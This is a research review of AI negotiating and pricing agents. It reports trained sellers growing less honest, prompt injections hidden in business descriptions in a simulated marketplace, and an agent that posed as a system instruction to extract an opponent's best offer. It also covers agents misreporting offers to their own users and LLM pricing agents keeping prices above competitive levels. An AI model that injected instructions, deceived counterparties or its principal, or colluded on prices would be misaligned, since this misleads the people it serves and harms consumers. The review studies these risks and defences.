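| Price after training the seller, as a share of the surplus | 35 points higher | 47 points higher |
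| Seller's honesty score | 0.44 lower | 0.72 lower |

The untrained model scored about 2 for honesty, so the largest drop took the score more than halfway from withholding information to actively misleading. The price changes went in the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000.

The seller trained with CISPO got buyers to pay slightly more than their own limits on average. Buyers' share of the surplus fell from 63% with the untrained seller to about -3% with the trained one. But the trained seller's deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower, so its higher prices overstate how much better it served its principal.

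Without messages, the CISPO seller's demands stayed just as high, but its deal rate against uninformed buyers fell from 76% to 30%, so it seems to have needed conversation to get extreme prices accepted. When only the buyer knew both limits, the CISPO buyer lost its price advantage without messages, while the GRPO buyer kept it. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that training taught buyers to exploit the text channel.

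In a third set-up, one model learned both roles by playing itself. Prices shifted towards the seller and more talks failed. With CISPO, the total gain fell from 90% to 83% of the available surplus when only the buyer was informed. The paper's main text gives a loss of up to 14 points for self-play, but in its appendix that figure is for the jointly trained model selling to an untrained buyer, and the loss for self-play is 8 points.

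Training an agent to make a profit can also help it resist pressure. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against sellers that begged, hurled insults or refused nearly every offer, and the trained buyer resisted these tactics better than general-purpose models. A principal might therefore want this training even for an agent that never tries to exploit anyone, although it is difficult to teach the resistance without also teaching dishonesty.

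### Manipulation and speed in a simulated marketplace

In a larger market, a business can also exploit a customer's agent before any haggling begins, by influencing which seller the agent chooses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft studied this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). In their simulation, agents for up to 100 customers searched among 300 restaurants or building contractors, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and paid for an order.

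The researchers gave some businesses dishonest descriptions containing invented credentials, fake reviews, warnings about competitors, or *prompt injections* (instructions hidden in text that an agent should treat only as information). A language model receives its principal's instructions and a stranger's message as text in the same input, so it can mistake one for the other.

Resistance varied greatly across models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although strong prompt injections sometimes worked on Gemini. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

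These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the tactics were fixed texts that nobody had optimised against a particular model. KataGo lost to opponents trained specifically to beat it, so passing such a test is weak evidence that an agent could withstand an attacker who practises against it.

Every model strongly favored whichever offer arrived first. Agents chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and, in most cases, almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, but the model still chose the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third.

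These rates don't measure how much customers lose, because taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better. A separate test suggests the loss can be large. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

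*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers still have a strong bias towards early options. It measures manipulation by calculating how much more a seller could charge because of a particular marketing cue. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, requires a model to overcome the first-proposal effect before the test tries to measure the model's preferences.

A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, but one of their results suggests it might work. When three identical businesses appeared together in a list of search results, the leading models chose each about equally often, but Qwen3-4B picked the third 57–67% of the time.

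Training may also help an agent to compare its options. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, three buyers opened with nearly identical low bids. The untrained seller pursued the highest bidder and got 1.5% of the surplus. After training, the seller quoted its list price to all three in turn. One buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18 and eventually paid $32.50, which gave the seller 85% of the surplus. However, the bias this seller overcame was towards the highest opening bid, not the earliest one.

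### Keeping binding offers apart from chat

If an agent negotiates entirely in conversation, an opponent can claim that a casual remark was a promise. Someone also has to decide what the two sides agreed. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each round of dialogue to extract the latest price and judge whether there was a deal. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, agents made binding offers through separate tools, which avoided both problems.

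But Bergemann and colleagues didn't compare this arrangement with ordinary chat, so we can't conclude from their low rate of loss-making deals that it protects agents. Magentic Marketplace already had separate actions for messages, order proposals and payments, and manipulation still worked because a persuaded agent could use the payment action to pay the wrong business.

*LLM-X* (2026) proposes an exchange for personal agents in which a gateway checks that every message follows a fixed format before delivering it. The paper presents this check as a defence against injections. It would catch malformed offers, but an injection inside a correctly formatted text field could still get through.

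A stricter version would prevent the part of the agent that sets prices from reading the opponent's prose. The programmed opponent in *TERMS-Bench* comes close to this, since its language model only puts into words the moves that a program has already chosen. The language model in such an agent can't lead it to accept a bad price. But an opponent could still exploit the agent by learning the program's pattern of concessions.

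### Enforcing price limits in software

An agent can exceed a limit set in its prompt, as some of Zhu and colleagues' agents did. Ordinary software can instead check every offer before it is sent. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with a seller that had a $90 minimum price and 50 simulated buyers that used tactics such as extremely low bids and requests for private information.

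Without the software, a seller running on GPT-5.4-mini agreed to a deal in 94% of 50 negotiations but broke at least one rule in 88%. Only 6 negotiations ended in a deal with no violation. With the software, 48 did, and no violation of the programmed rules got through.

In a separate test with the model Qwen-plus, a system that only blocked bad offers reached valid deals 60% of the time. The rate rose to 94% when the system also replaced each rejected offer with an acceptable one, for example by raising a price below $90 to $90.

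This guarantees that the seller won't go below its limit, but not that it will bargain well. The bicycle seller who accepts 10% of the surplus never breaks its $60 limit, so the software wouldn't prevent its $16 loss. Automatically replacing offers below the limit with the limit itself could even create a new weakness, because a buyer who discovers the rule can push for a lower price and get the limit.

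Price limits don't cover other kinds of harm. In a stress test with deliberately vulnerable instructions, Shi and colleagues found that sellers with only the hard limits committed violations in 57% of attacks with Qwen-plus and 53% with Claude. Adding three privacy rules, which the system had derived from earlier failures, reduced these rates to 31% and 25%. The rules covered payment details, promises to disclose information, and attempts to settle outside the platform. They also reduced the overall agreement rate, from 99% to 84% with Qwen-plus.

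Small tests of such safeguards can be unreliable. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) repeated the cases that had shown the largest apparent benefits in single runs, and the effects changed in both size and direction. Shi and colleagues' result for price limits is much too large to be explained by this kind of variation between runs. Their figures for the privacy rules are less certain, partly because a language model judged what counted as a violation.

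### Checking claims

A marketplace can easily check some false claims, for example by comparing a restaurant's supposed award with a public list or a seller's stock with its inventory records. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, tells buyers' agents to inspect profiles and ask for photos when an item's condition is unclear. It also tells agents to treat ownership, inventory and photographic evidence as hard constraints. Checks like these would address the fake credentials in Magentic Marketplace, although Bansal and colleagues didn't test them.

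A claim such as "I can't go below $75" is much harder to check, because only the seller and its principal know the limit. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) proposes a monitor, a third agent that follows the negotiation and warns the buyer before its next turn if it detects deception. The Edinburgh study suggests that this would be difficult. Its judges often disagreed about whether a statement was a lie or merely misleading, even though they had the full transcript and both true limits, whereas a monitor working for the buyer wouldn't know the seller's limit.

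## What happens when each side chooses its agent and instructions to win?

When each side picks the agent that will get it the best deal, both can end up with less than if they had picked milder agents. A tough agent does well against an opponent that gives way, so each side has a reason to use one, but two tough agents may never agree. Theorists have worked out remedies, but these only work if each side can see the other's instructions and rely on them, which ordinary prompts don't allow. In the largest competition so far, friendly agents earned more than unfriendly ones, mainly because they reached agreement more often.

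### A game between the principals

Suppose a deal creates a surplus of 10, and each principal chooses a soft or a tough agent before the talks begin. Two soft agents get 5 each. If a tough agent faces a soft one, the tough agent gets 8 and the soft agent gets 2. Two tough agents never agree and get nothing. In the bicycle sale, where the surplus is $40, each unit is worth $4. Two soft agents would trade at $80, a tough seller would get $92 from a soft buyer, and a tough buyer would pay a soft seller $68.

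The first number in each cell is the seller's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

| | Buyer picks soft | Buyer picks tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller picks soft** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Seller picks tough** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response depends on what the other side does. A tough agent earns more than a soft one against a soft opponent (8 instead of 5) but less against a tough opponent (0 instead of 2). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one side is tough and the other soft, and each principal prefers the one where its own agent is tough. If both principals choose soft agents, either could gain 3 by switching, so that outcome is not an equilibrium.

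If the two principals are in the same position and can't coordinate, nothing settles which of them should give way. The natural prediction is then the symmetric equilibrium, in which each picks tough with the same probability *p*. A principal will randomise only if both choices earn the same on average:

Soft: 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 5 − 3*p*

Tough: 8(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 8 − 8*p*

The two average payoffs are equal when 5*p* = 3, so each side picks tough with probability 3/5. Each then earns 5 − 3 × 3/5 = 3.2 on average, compared with 5 if both were soft. The talks fail whenever both are tough, which happens (3/5)² = 36% of the time.

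The same result can arise without any principal choosing at random, if 60% of principals use tough agents and 40% use soft ones. If fewer than 60% used tough agents, those agents would meet more opponents that give way and would earn more than soft ones, so some principals would switch to tough agents.

Making tough agents more effective leaves both sides worse off. If a tough agent could get 9 from a soft one instead of 8, the probability of picking tough would rise to 4/5, the talks would fail 64% of the time, and each side would earn only 1.8. A company that sold everyone this upgrade would make its customers poorer, although each of them would have a good reason to buy it. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue more generally that designing agents is itself a strategic game, that its equilibria can harm everyone, and that some form of mediation should realign the incentives.

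All of this assumes that a soft agent accepts 2 when it can't get more. Suppose it instead refuses such lopsided deals with probability *r*, giving up the 2 each time. A tough agent then earns 8(1 − *r*) against it on average, which is less than the 5 it would earn by being soft once *r* is above 3/8. Neither side can then gain by switching from soft to tough, so both picking soft becomes an equilibrium.

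### Delegation as commitment

In the game above, the principals choose without seeing each other's choice. If the seller can choose first and show the buyer a tough agent that nobody can change, the buyer does best by choosing a soft agent, and the seller gets 8. A principal can therefore do better with rigid instructions than with flexible ones.

Thomas Schelling explained the logic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A buyer who values a house at $20,000 wants the seller to believe that they won't pay more than $16,000. Just saying so isn't convincing, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with someone else and forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost them $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. The claim would now be true, and the buyer would only have to prove it to the seller.

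Schelling pointed out that a bargaining agent can serve the same purpose, either because its instructions are visible and hard to change or because its own incentives differ from its principal's. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more credibly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd modelled the point about incentives in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). The owners of two rival firms each hire a manager and decide how far the manager's pay should depend on sales as well as profit. For example, if the profit on each unit is $30 minus $1 for every unit the two firms produce in total, managers who maximise profit make 10 units each, and each firm earns $100. If only one owner also rewards sales, and the rival's manager knows it, that owner does best by setting pay so that its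 manager makes 15 units. The rival then cuts back to 7.5 units, and the first owner earns $112.50 while the rival earns $56.25. An owner can thus earn more profit by hiring a manager who pursues something other than profit alone. But when both owners do this, each firm makes 12 units and earns only $72.

More aggressive agents aren't always the best choice, even for a principal acting alone. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms with slightly different products compete by setting prices, each owner wants a manager who is less keen on sales, because a higher price encourages the rival to raise its price too.

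The commitment works only if the other side can observe it. A rival's manager who doesn't know about the sales bonus will keep making 10 units. If the firm makes 15 units against those 10, its margin is $5 per unit and its profit is $75, less than the original $100. Similarly, a tough prompt can't lead the opponent to give way before the talks start if the opponent never sees it. The opponent also has to know that the prompt is final, because a principal could show it a tough prompt and then secretly use a different one.

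Most AI agents don't meet these conditions. An agent can write that its instructions forbid it to sell below $92, but that proves no more than any other claim about its limit. Liang and Xu found that sellers often gained when their prompts overstated their patience, but that is a special case because both agents saw the overstated number.

Visible commitments are also dangerous because both sides may try to commit at the same time. In Vincent Crawford's model, from *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), each side attempts to tie itself to a demand before it knows how hard it will be to back down. The talks collapse if both demands turn out to be too hard to abandon. This can happen even though both sides know exactly how much there is to share.

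Principals are still tempted to send tough agents when those agents can't reliably hold firm. Suppose an agent told to be tough holds firm only half the time and otherwise gives way like a soft one. If both principals send such agents, the four outcomes in the table are equally likely, so each side earns (0 + 8 + 2 + 5)/4 = 3.75 on average. A principal that sent a soft agent instead would average only 3.50. Both therefore tell their agents to be tough, and a quarter of the talks fail.

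Software might eventually make commitments much easier to check, because two agents could inspect each other's code. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this transparency makes aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, but also lets agents verify cooperative ones. If there is even a short delay between locking in a demand and checking the other side's, both agents could lock in demands for 8 out of 10.

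### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In the tough/soft game, the principals could try to achieve one by both promising to send soft agents. In real negotiations, though, there are many possible deals, and the principals would have to agree on one themselves, which is the job they wanted to delegate. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that both principals can accept without predicting how their agents would have played.

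Their main example involves two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. An unarmed country that faces an armed one loses 5 and the other gains 5, so both commissions will arm. They then face this game, in which two demands lead to war:

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
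| **Country 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country arms, both can demand the desert without causing a war, and each then gets 1. The other payoffs stay the same. Under the proposal, both parliaments tell their commissions to stay unarmed but to choose as if both demanding the desert still gave each country −3. The commissions then face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, both now demand the desert without an army, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome keeps its old payoff, so the parliaments don't need to know how likely war was.

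The same trick can work for the bicycle. The agents bargain as before and still count a deadlock as zero, but the principals have signed a contract to trade at $80 if the agents deadlock. If the agents are still tough 60% of the time, each principal's average payoff rises from 3.2 to 5. However, the agents have to keep treating deadlock as a failure. If each agent's goal were its principal's money, both would always be tough, and the change would not be safe for a seller who would otherwise have got $92 and now gets $80.

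Oesterheld and Conitzer need several conditions:

- Each side can see the other's instructions, the instructions are binding, and each set applies only if the other side gives a matching one. Otherwise one parliament could promise to stay unarmed and the other could invade.
- The agents never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect how they play.
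- The agents play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.
- The agents play once, and can't make further commitments or delegate to somebody else.

They also prove that giving such instructions can be a Nash equilibrium between the principals. This requires that the default already gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff.

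Language models probably don't satisfy the condition about names. In the house sale described earlier, a description changed the split without changing either side's limit. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can affect play, and they leave such games out of their analysis. Two principals would need to test whether their agents treat a relabelled deadlock like a real one.

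The two sides can also disagree about which improvement to choose. Both may prefer a sale at $80 or $90 to deadlock, but the seller would rather have $90 and the buyer $80. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an improvement exists under their assumptions is NP-complete, so the search could take impractically long in large games. It becomes much easier if the principals can construct new options with any feasible payoffs.

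Sometimes only one side has to give unusual instructions. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource that the second robot manages. By default, the first robot steals from the resource, the second restricts access, and both get less done. The first robot's owner can limit it to honest use and adjust its goals so that its remaining choice of project looks the same as before. The second robot then has no reason to restrict access, and both owners gain at least one unit of utility whichever projects the robots choose. A one-sided change like this could suit an AI agent that faces a human, since the human doesn't have to reprogram anything.

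Later work loosens some of the requirements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) lets the principals' default programs play first and, if they fail to coordinate, replaces the outcome with one that is better for both principals. This is closer to what a company might do, since it could add a renegotiation step to its existing agent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the other side can verify only afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who decides which game other people will play, such as Chicken or a trivial game that pays them $5 each. The designer of a marketplace for agents is in roughly this position.

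### Estimating the table from real agents

The payoffs for soft and tough agents are invented, but researchers can estimate a payoff table by having real agents play each other many times. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues did this at the University of Michigan in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. Their agents divided a set of items that the two sides valued differently. The agents included language models, rule-based programs and negotiators trained for the task.

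The researchers treat each language model as a *meta-strategy*, because it turns a description of the bargaining situation into a strategy for that situation. Choosing which agent to send is then also a game. Its payoffs are the average results of each pairing, and its Nash equilibrium is a mix of agents. The researchers judge each agent by how it does at that equilibrium.

The tough/soft game shows that a simple average over all opponents can be misleading. When 10% of agents are tough, a tough agent averages 7.2 and a soft one 4.7. When 90% are tough, the tough agent averages 0.8 and the soft one 2.3. Anyone could therefore make an agent look good by filling the tournament with opponents it does well against. The equilibrium mix consists of agents that principals would have reason to keep using.

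Effectiveness and joint welfare rose together in the Michigan study. Adding a third kind of agent to the tough/soft game shows how this can happen even when each agent is out for itself. The new agent starts out tough and gives way only if its opponent won't. Against the equilibrium mix, it gets 8 from the 40% of opponents that are soft and 2 from the 60% that are tough, for an average of 4.4, while the other two kinds average 3.2. It does better for its principal partly because it never deadlocks with either of them, so each pair shares the full 10, whereas a tough agent and its opponent share only 4 on average.

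Dividing items adds another reason. Suppose one side values a book at 8 and a hat at 2, and the other values the book at 2 and the hat at 8. If each takes the item it prefers, both get 8. A negotiator that discovers this split helps the other side as much as its own.

Some of the language models gave in to a rigid opponent. This can be the right response in a single negotiation, since 2 is better than nothing, but it is a weakness over many negotiations, because other principals can profit by sending rigid agents against a model that reliably gives in.

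### What won the MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) reports the largest test of instructions that people wrote to win. The researchers invited people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The 278 participants produced 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in the results came from the prompts and from chance.

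Participants could practise on the sale of a used lamp, and their agents then haggled over the price of a table in a preliminary round. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three settings. One was the sale of a chair, where only the price was negotiable. The others were a rental contract and a job offer, which had several terms, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. Agents that failed to reach a deal scored zero for the chair and 500 out of a possible 3,500 points in the other two settings.

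The judges looked at how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how quickly the talks ended, and what impression the agent left on its counterpart. Because that impression counted, an agent could win overall without getting the most money.

GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (being friendly and understanding of the other side's needs) and for *dominance* (being assertive about one's own needs). A prompt can score high on both.

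Across all negotiations, warmer agents claimed more value in the chair sale, earned more points in the other settings, created more joint value and left a better impression. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and their advantage in joint value was no longer statistically significant. They did better overall because they reached deals more often. For example, an agent that reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and averages 5 points per deal earns 4.5 points per negotiation, while one that reaches a deal in 60% and averages 6 points per deal earns 3.6.

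Dominant agents claimed more in the chair sale, even when failed talks counted as zero, and in all settings they got better terms when they reached a deal. They also had longer conversations, which often ended without agreement. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, so being friendly didn't seem to cancel the benefit of being firm.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents that illustrate the difference. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Opponents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to put rapport above everything, but also to use whatever it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it.

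Opponents that walk away from a ruthless agent are like the soft agents that refuse to accept 2. If they walk away often enough, toughness is no longer an advantage. The agents in the competition couldn't see each other's prompts either, so a ruthless prompt couldn't serve as a commitment. This may also help explain why aggressive instructions made no clear difference in *Project Deal*.

The competition doesn't prove that adding warmth to a prompt causes better results, because nobody assigned warmth at random, and people who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways. The results also depend on which other agents compete. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side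 behaves.

### Tactics that work only on machines

One of the best agents at claiming value in the MIT competition was "Inject+Voss". In a message that looked like a system instruction, it asked its opponent for three offers, ranging from an opening offer to a best and final one. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me" and told the opponent to "be as honest as possible". It then used a technique from the negotiation author Chris Voss, replying "How am I supposed to do that?" whenever the opponent proposed anything worse than the best and final offer it had revealed.

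However, Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall score. A principal who only wants a cheap chair wouldn't mind leaving a bad impression, so the competition's scoring discouraged the tactic more than an anonymous marketplace would.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its prompt required it to work out its role and goals, the importance of each term, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer, and to hide this preparation from its opponent. Vaccaro and colleagues report that what appears to be the same agent earned the most points in the negotiations with several terms, ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and left the second-best impression.

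Both tactics probably gained from the weakness of GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason at length unless told to. Newer models often do so by default, and some resist injected instructions much better, so a principal would gain less from either tactic today. The researchers noticed these tactics because the agents that used them did well, but didn't test them systematically.

### How much of the principal ends up in the agent

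In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra used the sale of a used Toyota Camry to test whether people's agents get similar deals when they all run on the same model. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's, and could run as many simulated negotiations as they liked before submitting the prompts. For comparison, people also negotiated with each other.

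Everyone had the same goal, because their bonus depended only on how much surplus their two agents captured. An even split in both roles earned $2. The agents' results still varied at least as much as those of human negotiators. Chance would explain some of this variation, but when the researchers paired each agent with many opponents, the results differed systematically depending on who had written the prompt.

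The principals' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, and numerical representations of their prompts explained 63%. The agents had no information about their principals, so these characteristics could affect the results only through the prompts. Some patterns were the reverse of those between human negotiators, so a person who haggles badly won't necessarily write a bad prompt. Using better models made little difference.

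Imas and colleagues use *machine fluency* to mean the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals. Unequal fluency could make outcomes unequal even when everyone has access to the same model. It also complicates the tough/soft game, because a principal who wants a tough agent may not be able to write one.

Many people would rather not let an AI bargain for them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people different kinds of AI help in the three-player chip-trading game described earlier. An adviser recommended offers, a coach commented on the person's own ideas, and a delegate acted alone. All three used the same model. Participants preferred the adviser (44%) to the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gain. With the other two, people often ignored or changed the AI's proposals, and the changes made the trades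 less valuable.

The delegates also increased the surplus of players without one by 21.6%, because they made better offers. That game had many unexploited trades, so an agent could help its principal without taking anything from the others.

Principals can get better deals by staying in touch with their agents, at least when haggling over money. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In some, one side's agent could consult a user, simulated by another language model, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. In the others, both agents had only written descriptions of what their users wanted. Having a user raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average. The gain was 36% in a simple sale and close to zero in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where finding good trades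 matters as well as bargaining hard.

The gain was 7.0% when the user spoke only at the start, and it disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you". When a user was present, the agents also misled or wrongly pressured the other side about twice as often. In 14.3% of games they did something similar to their own user, for example by reporting an offer of $48 as $52. This behavior didn't get them better deals, and it happened even when the user sent only neutral messages.

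In Pan and colleagues' experiments, only one side had a user at a time. In the simple sale, any price gain for an attentive user comes from the other side, so two attentive users can't both expect 36% more.

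## Do pricing agents for rival sellers compete or collude?

Pricing agents often settle well above the competitive price, even when nobody tells them to collude and they can't talk to each other. This can happen even when the agents run on different models. Some mixed markets end up with higher prices than markets where every seller uses the same model, while others end up close to the competitive price. The agents may not be colluding in the sense economists usually mean, because they rarely do much to punish a rival that undercuts them.

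### Why patient sellers can keep prices high

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two shops, undercutting is the best response whatever the other shop does. That changes if the shops face each other every day, because a shop that undercuts today can expect its rival to undercut tomorrow. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high this way without any agreement. The resulting price is *supracompetitive*, meaning above the Nash equilibrium price of a single round.

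The simplest strategy of this kind is the *grim trigger*. Each seller charges the high price until somebody undercuts, and then everyone charges the competitive price forever. Let *H* be a seller's profit per round when all prices are high, *N* its profit in competition, and *U* its profit in the one round when it undercuts the others. With a discount factor of *d*, a seller that never undercuts earns:

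*H* + *dH* + *d*²*H* + … = *H* / (1 − *d*)

A seller that undercuts earns *U* now and *N* in every later round:

*U* + *dN* / (1 − *d*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and rearranging shows that undercutting doesn't pay if:

*d* ≥ (*U* − *H*) / (*U* − *N*)

For the two shops, whose payoffs were 3, 5 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a market with four sellers of similar but not identical products, which cost $1 a unit to make. In competition they charge $1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round, in dollars per potential customer. A monopolist that owned all four would charge $2.05, and each would then earn 0.20. If three sellers charge $2.05, the fourth does best by undercutting them at about $1.61, which earns it about 0.355 in that round. The threshold is therefore:

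(0.355 − 0.20) / (0.355 − 0.08) ≈ 0.56

With only two sellers in the same kind of market, the threshold is about 0.39, because an undercutter has fewer rivals to take customers from. A firm that changes its prices daily easily meets either threshold, since a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today.

Colluding is harder if price cuts can go unnoticed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to this case. If an undercutter in Lee's market had only a 50% chance of being caught, the threshold would rise from 0.56 to 0.72.

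High prices can last when the threshold is met, but they aren't guaranteed to. Charging $1.33 in every round is also an equilibrium, and so are many prices in between. The theory doesn't predict which of these equilibria a particular pair of pricing programs will reach, if any.

### Collusion or bad learning?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had copies of a simple learning program set prices in a two-seller version of this market. The program used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of how profitable each price is likely to be, given the prices in the previous round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. The programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, which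 is more forgiving than a grim trigger.

Other economists dispute that such programs are colluding. As Lee recounts, Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) showed that similarly high prices can result from too little experimentation. A program that stops trying lower prices before it discovers that undercutting is profitable will stay at a high price, even if its rival would never punish it. Customers pay too much either way, but a better learner would start undercutting only if the high prices came from poor experimentation rather than a real threat of punishment.

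Some learning programs reach high prices without threats. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB, 20 had reached competitive prices after ten million rounds. Two UCB programs facing each other stayed near the highest price allowed. UCB learns only from its own past profits, so it cannot respond to a particular price cut by its rival.

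### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need a very long time to learn, which limits their use in real shops. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced them with GPT-4, which needs no such training. In each of 300 rounds, two agents set prices after seeing both sellers' prices and their own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds. Each agent could also leave notes for itself. The prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. It also didn't say that the rival was an AI, so the agents had no reason to cooperate based on their similarity.

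The researchers compared two versions of the prompt. The "profit" version repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. The "undercutting" version suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and added that a seller who charges less than a competitor usually sells more. Agents given either prompt charged more than the competitive price of $1.47. Those given the undercutting prompt charged $1.69 on average, while those given the profit prompt charged more than that and earned close to monopoly profits.

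Fish and colleagues found similar results with a newer model. When they repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged $1.79, compared with a monopoly price of $1.93. But the results vary by model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran the same experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive level. Only 29% did with the undercutting prompt, and the average price was below that level.

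Fish and colleagues also gave one agent the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. They found that both still charged prices above the competitive level, but the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A seller that cares only about its own profit therefore can't simply pick the prompt that leads to the highest prices when every seller uses it.

### How much do the agents punish?

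Fish and colleagues found that warnings about price wars in an agent's notes affect what it charges. They went back to earlier points in the experiment, replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid a price war, and had it set its price again. The price rose by about 4 cents on average. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

The agents also responded to each other's prices, but only mildly. With the profit prompt, a 10-cent cut by one seller typically led the other to cut by about 1 cent in the next round, which would build up to about 2 cents if the first cut lasted. That isn't enough to deter a rational seller from undercutting. A seller whose rival charges $1.80 and reacts this weakly could earn about 7% more by permanently dropping its price to $1.65. These averages can hide a few harsh reactions, but the agents' caution seems to do more to keep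 prices high than any punishment they would actually face.

Rivals can exploit agents like this. In an experiment by Bichler and colleagues, a language-model agent competed against a learning algorithm that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm kept its price just below the agent's and took 71% of their combined profit over 300 rounds. The agent gave up its high price only after about 200 rounds.

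### What happens when sellers differ

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between sellers prevent high prices. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompts gave "patient" agents a discount factor of 0.95 and "short-sighted" agents a discount factor of 0. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

The last column of this table uses Lee's scale. For each number of sellers, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The percentages can be calculated from the prices by assuming that every seller charges the average price.

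| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 91% |
| Two patient, with models of different sizes | $1.78 | 21% | 87% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 49% |
| Two patient, one unable to see the other's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 36% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 100% |
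| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 57% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | 36% |

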